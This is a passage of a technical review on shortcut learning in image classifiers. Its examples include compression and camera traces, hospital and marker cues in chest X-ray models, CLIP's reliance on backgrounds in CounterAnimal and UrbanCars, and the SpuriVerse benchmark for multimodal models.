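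In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues used real camera settings. They sorted captions from LAION into 6,238 topics and made three training sets of 6.4 million images each. The first kept the natural association between topic and camera settings (Cramér's V of 0.255). The second raised it to 0.396 by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, and the third lowered it to 0.166 by evening out the topics. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were consistently misled more by the type of camera, and those trained on the set with the weakest tended to be misled less. The effect on how well camera settings could be read from the networks' representations was less clear.

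This experiment is closer to how large models learn, but it gives weaker evidence about the cause. Recompressing a picture changes almost nothing else about it, whereas here the researchers changed the correlation by choosing different pictures. The networks trained on the strongest correlation also did worst at recognising objects, which could be partly because their training images were less varied.

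Without an artificial correlation, the effect was small. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had a distraction score of 2.7 points for compression and 3.5 for camera type, in tests designed to make these traces as misleading as possible.

### Why removing one trace reduced the others

Stojnić and colleagues tried two ways of reducing this sensitivity. One was to blur the training images, distort their colours and sometimes turn them grey. The other was to add a linear layer to a finished network and train it so that a classifier could no longer tell how an image had been compressed. This layer learned only from compression settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera:

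| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Distraction by compression | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera | Object accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Altered training images | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

They say this contradicts Li and colleagues. It does contradict the idea that reducing one shortcut always increases another, but differences between the two experiments could explain both results.

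The most likely explanation is that compression, resizing and cameras leave overlapping marks in the fine detail of an image. When Stojnić and colleagues tied compression to category, their networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, neither of which had been tied to category. If a network detects all three with much the same features, suppressing those features should make it less sensitive to all three. By contrast, a forest road and a cow have little in common, so a network can stop using one and still recognise the other.

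The networks also differed in how much they could gain by switching to another cue. In UrbanCars, the second cue predicts the label 95% of the time, so a network gains a lot by switching to it. In ImageNet, compression is naturally only very weakly correlated with category, and the other traces may be too. The added layer gained nothing by switching, because it was never trained to name the object.

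Stojnić and colleagues also measured sensitivity only to other traces of the same general kind. Their networks might have come to rely more on backgrounds, for instance, without any change in the table's scores. A fairer comparison with UrbanCars would be to tie two different traces strongly to the category, train against one of them with the labels still in use, and measure whether the network's reliance on the other changes.

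Reducing the traces may also help models recognise unfamiliar kinds of images. Altering the training images, with changes that included greyscale and blur, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. But greyscale and blur also discourage the model from using colour and fine texture, which sketches lack, so the improvement may not come from ignoring the camera's traces.

Generated images can have the same problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on Stable Diffusion images that were all compressed in the same way, and the networks were still sensitive to compression and resizing. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces of this processing from the photographs it was trained on. If so, the images of dogs in Spawrious may differ by breed in ways that nobody intended or can see.

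### Searching for unplanned shortcuts

Li and colleagues discovered the watermark by looking at pictures of cartons. A person can't check 1,000 categories this way, let alone find an invisible trace, so several recent methods are meant to automate the search. Each needs a way to tell a real shortcut from a false alarm.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) starts with images the network handles poorly, on the assumption that the shortcut fails in many of them, and looks for concepts that set them apart. On Waterbirds, a comparison using CLIP picked out "sea", "ocean", "harbor" and "forest". A language model that summarised captions was less reliable, and its proposals included pirate-themed settings. The method then uses statistical tests to choose which proposals to accept. Depending on the run, the first round of the search confirmed every true shortcut in one or two of three datasets by a strict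 standard, and in two or three by a lenient one.

A method that learns from the images a network misclassifies failed on the hard many-to-many split of Spawrious. Such a method cannot find a shortcut that has caused no errors. The network made between 0 and 5 errors per breed on the available images, none of which showed a breed in an unfamiliar place.

Another approach is to look inside the network. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained a second network to approximate a vision model's internal calculations using units that are easier to interpret, each ideally responding to one concept. They call a concept spurious if it strongly influences the unit for a category but rarely appears in pictures of that category. In an ImageNet model, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had already found both, which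 is reassuring, but two known cases cannot show how often the method wrongly labels a concept spurious.

In a separate check that the links they found matter to the model, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most influential concepts for a category with their average values. CLIP's accuracy over 50 categories fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts in the same way did not lower it. This drop shows that the model uses the influential concepts, but not that they are spurious. Their rule for deciding whether a concept is spurious has a weakness, because it counts any concept that is both influential and common as causal. If nearly all the cows in the pictures stood on grass, the rule would classify grass as causal.

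In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for the parts of an image that a shortcut occupies and group images in which these parts are similar. They check the results by masking regions or suppressing them inside the network. However, someone first has to name an attribute that might be a shortcut, such as a person's gender, so the method can find new locations for a suspected shortcut but not shortcuts that nobody suspected.

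A more direct check is to edit the image and see whether the answer changes. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) has a language model do this repeatedly. The language model proposes biases that a classifier might have, writes code to test them on suitable images, and revises its list based on the classifier's scores.

*S²COPE* (2026) applies the check to photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured calibration patches that appear more often with benign lesions. The method produced descriptions such as "green circular patch" and "orange circular marker" without any prior information about the patches. When the researchers inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had classified correctly, it misclassified 74.9% of them. They then used labels for the patches to decide which of the discovered concepts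 to filter out, removed the matching training images and retrained the final classifier. Inserting a patch still caused it to misclassify 59.9% of such pictures.

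## Chest X-rays: models that recognised the hospital

Hospitals differ in both their equipment and their patients, so the traces that imaging equipment and compression leave in medical images can be closely related to the diagnosis. In ImageNet, such traces are only weakly related to what a picture shows.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this difference is real, because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the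 Indiana patients were outpatients. But the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues trained a standard network on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

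| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled images, but within each hospital it did no better than a network trained only on that hospital's images. Recognising the hospital helps a great deal in ranking a patient from Mount Sinai against one from the NIH, but it can't help rank two patients from the same hospital.

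A program that ignores the lungs and only recognises the hospital can reach a high AUC when disease rates differ between hospitals. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images from hospital A, 340 (34%) of them with pneumonia, and 3,000 from hospital B, 30 (1%) of them with pneumonia. The program gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, counting ties as half. Hospital A supplies 340 of the 370 images with pneumonia, and B supplies 2,970 of the 3,630 without it, so the program ranks the pair correctly with probability (340/370) × (2,970/3,630) ≈ 0.752. Both images come from the same hospital, and therefore tie, with probability 0.233. The AUC is 0.752 + 0.233/2 ≈ 0.87. If the two hospitals had the same disease rate, it would be 0.5.

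On the real pooled test set, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. But the high pooled score doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.862 on the same set, even though it had seen no NIH images and so couldn't have learned that the hospitals' rates differ. It may have given higher scores to sicker patients.

### Recognising the hospital, and using it

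Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The network partly used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. It did not need the token, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a classifier that also learned to tell four public X-ray collections apart, and attributes this to factors including scanners, image processing and embedded text.

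The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by department without error, on 5,805 images from inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

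A network that can learn to name the hospital need not use this ability to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but they varied how it was split:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
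| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on new images from the same two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. This is much stronger evidence that it used the hospital than its drop in performance on the Indiana images. That drop is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. Less varied examples of the disease may also explain some of the drop, since 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases in the most lopsided training sets came from a single hospital.

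### COVID-19: every positive from one source

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned.

They built their first dataset in the usual way. The positives were 408 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives were the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. Disease and source therefore coincided perfectly, so Group DRO would not help, as in the many-to-many version of Spawrious. Removing every trace of the source from the representation would not help either, because the source and disease labels are identical.

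When DeGrave and colleagues tested these networks on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 that a radiologist could see, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not explain it. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the first dataset produced a similar fall, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from a single region.

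They then looked for the cues responsible using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also often highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but not what change would alter its answer. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and one to do the reverse. They were trained to produce images that another network couldn't distinguish from real X-rays, and passing an image through both generators had to restore the original. The generators changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers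 reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, so the alterations included most of what the classifiers relied on, but this result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the lungs and how much from the markers.

The researchers manually swapped the markers on a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders of a negative patient to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. All three changes were significantly larger than those from random patches of the same size. Because these edits are interventions on the image, they show that markers and positioning caused the output to change, at least in these examples.

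DeGrave and colleagues also found that a good score at another hospital can come from shortcuts. Positioning differed between positive and negative patients in a similar way in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex at the new hospitals too. From several experiments, they infer that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance, though they did not measure this directly.

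Later tests support these doubts about the early COVID-19 results. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* retested published models on data from several hospitals. Its results contradict the original reports, many of which gave AUCs above 0.90. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one image property. Sharpness and contrast distinguished positives from negatives in COVIDx, a widely available pooled dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

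In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution supply both positive and negative images. The pneumonia study suggests that this is not quite enough, because both of its hospitals supplied both kinds and the network still used the difference in their pneumonia rates.

### When a cue outside the anatomy is legitimate

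Nobody planted these shortcuts, so there is no complete list of them. They also occur together. At Mount Sinai, the manufacturer, colour scheme and text on the image all varied by department, so removing one cue would leave the others.

Some of the cues are also clinically informative. A portable scanner doesn't cause pneumonia, but staff use it for sicker patients, who are more likely to have pneumonia. Researchers have to decide whether a network may use such a cue, and they can't decide that from the image alone.

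One view is that a classifier should not use the direction of the X-ray beam to predict pneumonia. Janizek, Erion and colleagues trained a classifier to ignore whether the beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front (*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, 2020). It predicted pneumonia at outside hospitals better than an ordinary classifier did, and better than classifiers trained with earlier methods for handling such cues.

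The case for keeping stable cues is that doctors use context too. Suppose the appearance of the lungs in an X-ray doubles the odds of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai's rates, the probability would then be 58% for a patient on a ward and 49% for one in the emergency department. Those are the right answers as long as the rates hold, and a network that ignored the department would be wrong about both. DeGrave gave a similar example to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's school of computer science. A network might judge that a patient is elderly and infer a higher risk of COVID-19. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", but objected that doctors would not expect it or be able to see it. A doctor who already knows the patient's age might then count age twice.

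A cue can be reliably linked to a disease across hospitals and still be unsuitable for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain into the chest, so the drain is a sign of pneumothorax almost anywhere. Zech and colleagues point out that a network relying on drains could miss the condition in emergency patients, who don't have one yet. They add that networks exploiting common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use. The drain would be a good cue for a program that searches old records for cases of pneumothorax, but it is useless for one meant to alert emergency doctors, because it appears only after someone has made the diagnosis. So a cue outside the anatomy seems legitimate only if it is available before the decision the model is meant to support, keeps its link to the disease where the model will be used, and is known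 to the people who read the output.

### Medical foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, tested two of them and two smaller networks by editing X-rays. The study's tool adds a chosen disease to a real image and is designed to leave the rest unchanged. Two radiologists checked 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six diseases kept in the study, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of cases.

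Adding one disease to a normal X-ray raised the models' scores for other diseases. In Ark+, the foundation model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, adding other diseases raised the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 points.

The edits often had the unintended effect of adding an enlarged heart, which appeared in 92% of the images with added lung fluid and 35% to 50% of the others. Some of the rise may therefore be correct. Some diseases also occur together, so one can be real evidence for another.

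Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on NIH images together with edited versions of them. Its AUC for pneumonia on NIH data was 0.746, compared with 0.678 for a network trained only on real NIH images. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, the gain was smaller, from 0.664 to 0.675. Ark+, which had much more training data, scored 0.877 on PadChest despite its shortcuts. The new network also tended to underrate a disease when another was present, probably because each edited image had only one added disease, which introduced a new spurious correlation.

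Unlike that study, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), a preprint by de Jong and colleagues, tested whether models recognise the hospital. It covered ten models for microscope images of tissue. The models' representations identified the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the accuracy for the centre was 93% to 99% for all but one model. When classifiers built on these models named the wrong cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of another cancer from the same centre. Biological features outweighed the centre's in only one model, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also cites a comparison of 20 models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

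Evidence on chest drains is less clear. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a medical version of CLIP on pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without, compared with 0.940 and 0.770 for an older network in an earlier study. MedCLIP may still rely on drains despite the small gap, because a drain cannot help to rank images that all have one. Another network also produced the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected had a drain despite being labelled as having none.

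## Large pretrained models: CounterAnimal and SpuriVerse

In a small dataset, a shortcut can work nearly every time. Web images are more varied and include, for example, cows on beaches, so any one shortcut should be less useful to a model trained on hundreds of millions of them. Researchers hoped this would be true of models such as CLIP, and early results seemed to support it.

Before that, researchers had tried to break the correlations deliberately. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built the test set ObjectNet (2019) from photographs in which they varied an object's background, rotation and viewpoint so that none of these correlated with the label. Mao and colleagues (2020) used an image generator to change factors such as viewpoint and background in training images, so that networks trained on them would favour features that are robust to such interventions. Both approaches require someone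 to decide in advance which factors to vary, whereas CLIP's training data contain whatever people put on the web.

CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picking the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on the test's categories.

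CLIP held up much better than networks trained on ImageNet when tested on altered versions of ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concluded that the main reason was which images the training set contained, rather than the number of images, the use of language or the training objective. If so, CLIP could still pick up any correlation common on the web. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found signs of this on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Every Waterbirds image shows a bird pasted onto a background, so the pasting can't explain the difference.

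### A test made for CLIP

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that the usual tests flatter CLIP because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. They built CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead:

1. Download 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and discard unclear or mislabelled ones.
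2. Label each photograph with one of 14 backgrounds, such as snow, grass or sky.
3. Run one CLIP model on the photographs and keep the animals for which its accuracy varies by more than 5 points between backgrounds.
4. For each of these animals, put the background with the highest accuracy in the "easy" group and the one with the lowest in the "hard" group.

This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Wang and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common, but they grouped them by CLIP's accuracy, not by how often each background appears in its training data.

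All 21 CLIP models tested did worse on the hard group. In the table, the letters indicate the size of the network, from B (smallest) to bigG (largest), and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
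| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B/32, LAION-400M (used for selection) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and networks trained on carefully filtered data, such as DataComp-1B, are more robust. Adding data alone did not reliably help. For the B/16 network, going from 400 million images to 2 billion reduced the drop only from 20.9 points to 20.0.

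Size and filtering look less helpful when judged by the ratios. Larger networks make fewer mistakes on both groups, which also shrinks the gap between them, but a hard background still multiplies the error rate by 1.5 to 2.1 in all 21 models. The largest network is no better than the mid-sized ones by this measure. It is still the best choice for a user who wants few errors, but its smaller drop in accuracy may reflect better recognition in general rather than less reliance on backgrounds.

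### Is CLIP worse than an ImageNet network?

Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained only on ImageNet were more robust to these background changes than CLIP. The project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls this surprising, but it is less so given how they chose the photographs. Building a test from the backgrounds on which CLIP did worst puts CLIP at a disadvantage, just as tests built from the failures of ImageNet networks favored CLIP.

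Part of the gap can come from chance. If a model recognises an animal 70% of the time on every background, and there are four backgrounds with 140 photographs each, its best and worst measured accuracies will still differ by about 8 points on average, enough to pass the 5-point threshold. Another model will show some of the same gap if it tends to misclassify the same individual photographs, and two CLIP models probably share more of these photographs than a CLIP model and an ImageNet network do.

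The B/32 results roughly indicate how much the selection process affected the model used for it. That model's drop was 30.2 points, compared with 24.2 and 23.5 for networks of the same design trained on LAION-2B and OpenAI's data, though its smaller training set may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they biased the dataset towards CLIP to expose CLIP's own spurious correlations, and they left out both the B/32 design and LAION-400M when they studied model size and training data. The drops in the other CLIP models show that the problem is not limited to one network, but they do not establish that ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds overall.

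### How much of the drop is due to the background?

The easy and hard groups contain different photographs, so they may differ in more than background. For example, a vulture in a tree may be partly hidden or in a pose that is harder to recognise.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the background. They used a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, to cut out each animal, put it on plain grey and enlarge it. The gap for an L/14 CLIP model fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained. They used the correct label to choose among the cut-outs, which could inflate accuracy, but a version without the label gave almost the same gap, 8.8 points. Enlarging the animal may also have helped more in one group than the other, so the 6.5-point drop is only a rough estimate of the background's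 contribution.

A second analysis puts that contribution much lower. In *Concept Regions Matter* (posted in November 2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi group an image's patches into clusters based on how similarly CLIP represents them. They block the model's access to one cluster at a time and measure how much the match between image and label falls. They count an error as background-driven if the clusters that matter most for the wrong answer lie mainly outside the animal.

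On CounterAnimal, a B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, respectively, to the background. If those attributions are correct, the background caused errors on about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains less than 2 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah.

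This method probably undercounts errors caused by the background, because even a small contribution from the background can change the model's answer when two animals look similar. Suppose a jaguar's body contributes 5.0 points to "jaguar" and 4.8 to "cheetah", and the grassland behind it adds 0.5 to "cheetah". The model answers "cheetah", by 5.3 to 5.0. Over 90% of the winning score comes from the animal, so the error would count as a confusion between similar animals, even though the model would have answered correctly without the grass. Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background, which detects such cases.

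### Changing one factor at a time

Agarwal and colleagues also made a dataset, COVAR, to separate the effects that CounterAnimal mixes. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They then altered each of these 33,000 images in 11 ways: four changes of size, two of viewpoint, two flips, a rotation, a crop and a shift in position. Including the unaltered versions, the dataset has 396,000 images.

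The new backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of a B/16 CLIP model by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some categories, while it fell by more than 50 points for others. Agarwal and colleagues then tested 18 CLIP variants and related models, and the table below shows five of them. Its right-hand columns give the share of errors that the researchers attribute to the background.

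| Model and training data | Accuracy: new background | Accuracy: plus new viewpoint | Accuracy: plus new size | Background errors: new background | Background errors: plus new viewpoint | Background errors: plus new size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 22.9% | 50.7% |
| B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 30.5% |
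| L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 30.2% |
| bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 19.6% | 32.7% |
| H/14, high resolution, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 16.8% | 30.4% |

Changing the viewpoint roughly halved accuracy, but the share of background errors stayed about the same, so the background explains little of the drop. Horizontal flips and shifts had little effect.

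Showing objects at a new size lowered accuracy about as much and also roughly doubled the share of background errors. Models may well rely more on the surroundings when the object is small. But a small object also leaves more background in the picture, so the regions that influence an answer are more likely to fall there even if the model doesn't favor any region.

COVAR changes these factors one at a time, but only in images that already have a new background, so it can't show how a change of size alone affects accuracy on a cow in a meadow. The image editor may also damage the object, particularly when it has to generate a new viewpoint, so the 23.8-point fall may not be due only to the background. Editing each picture to give it another typical background would show how much of the fall comes from the editing itself.

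### Does scale help?

CounterAnimal suggests that larger networks do better, and *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP variants were better at telling real examples of a category from images that contain only its spurious features. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos), the largest study so far, qualifies this. It tested 194 publicly available models that match images with text, from 16 families trained on 24 datasets. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

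They measured overall accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where gender is the one spurious feature, and on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object both are. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
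| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Model size is almost useless for predicting performance on UrbanCars, and ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor too. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6%, respectively, on the worst group in UrbanCars.

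Larger models often differ from smaller ones in more than size, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. Over 26 comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The average loss on UrbanCars comes from the nine comparisons involving SigLIP and SigLIP2, Google's relatives of CLIP, in which the larger model lost an average of 14.9 points. In the other 17, it gained an average of 1.5. The results are also erratic. In one SigLIP2 series, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4%, then rose to 50.4%, as the network grew.

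Such swings may come partly from the wording of the categories. The models had to choose between phrases like "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a truck car". A model biased towards "truck" would have a low worst-group accuracy even if it ignored the background. When Sarridis and colleagues used a different set of 80 phrasings, the correlation between size and UrbanCars performance rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak. But the surroundings matter for at least some models. Rubinstein and colleagues raised an L/14 CLIP model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 87.2% to 95.2% by isolating objects from their surroundings, without using the labels.

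Breaking down the UrbanCars results by type of conflict helps reconcile them with CounterAnimal. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted with it, 0.25 when only the object did and 0.16 when both did. CounterAnimal varies only the background, and larger models still tend to be more accurate on it. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps them when the context is right but becomes unreliable when several cues are misleading at once.

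They conclude that training data predict robustness better than model size does. The correlations support this, but the case for simply collecting more data is weak. The sample includes models trained on only 13 million images, which average 3.8% on ImageNet and so are unlikely to resist shortcuts. Increasing the training set from 1 billion to 12.8 billion unfiltered images raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.0% to 74.7%, but the average UrbanCars score fell from 62.0% to 60.8%.

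The evidence on filtering is also mixed. Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on the filtered DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size, averaged 54.1%. They attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different networks. Other pairs in the same results show no benefit from filtering. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B averaged 62.0%, the same as those trained on the unfiltered billion images, and models trained on the curated MetaCLIP-400M averaged 47.5%, against 60.3% for the loosely filtered LAION-400M. Some filtered datasets clearly produce robust models, but curation doesn't guarantee robustness, and it would be useful to know what the good filters remove.

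Smaller patches seem to help on UrbanCars. Increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 6.8 points in seven matched comparisons. On CelebA, the same change raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points. Smaller patches probably matter more when the relevant object is one of several in a scene than when a face fills the picture.

### Shortcuts in models that answer questions

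Multimodal models such as GPT-4o can answer almost any question about an image, so no one can list in advance the labels and features that might be correlated. Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, therefore started from mistakes and worked backwards:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests. It got 11,225 wrong.
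2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain, and what the misleading feature was. It proposed 1,717.
3. Human annotators checked the proposals and accepted 194.
4. For each accepted question, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one including the misleading feature and one without it. An image generator made ten pictures of each, which people checked.
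5. They kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max did at least 30 points better on the pictures without the feature.

In one example, a model is asked about the weather in a picture of someone holding an umbrella in sunshine, and it answers "rainy". If it answers "sunny" for a similar picture without the umbrella, the umbrella probably caused the error. Step 5 thus approximates an intervention on the image, although the generator creates a new scene each time instead of removing the umbrella from the original.

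The result is SpuriVerse, with 124 types of spurious correlation. Each has one original question and ten generated pictures containing the misleading feature, for 1,364 questions in all. In about 37% of the types, the model goes by the most prominent thing in the picture, and in another 33% by objects that usually appear together. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models and compared the results with ordinary questions drawn at random from the same sources:

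| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

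The best score on the original questions, 35.0%, is below chance. A fairly small open model achieved it, which is a reason to doubt the ranking.

### What the selection does to the scores

GPT-4o comes last on the original questions because they are all questions it had already got wrong. On the generated images, which test the same correlations, it comes third, just behind o3 and o4-mini. If it would otherwise have done about as well as those two on the original questions, selecting questions it had got wrong lowered its score by around 15 points.

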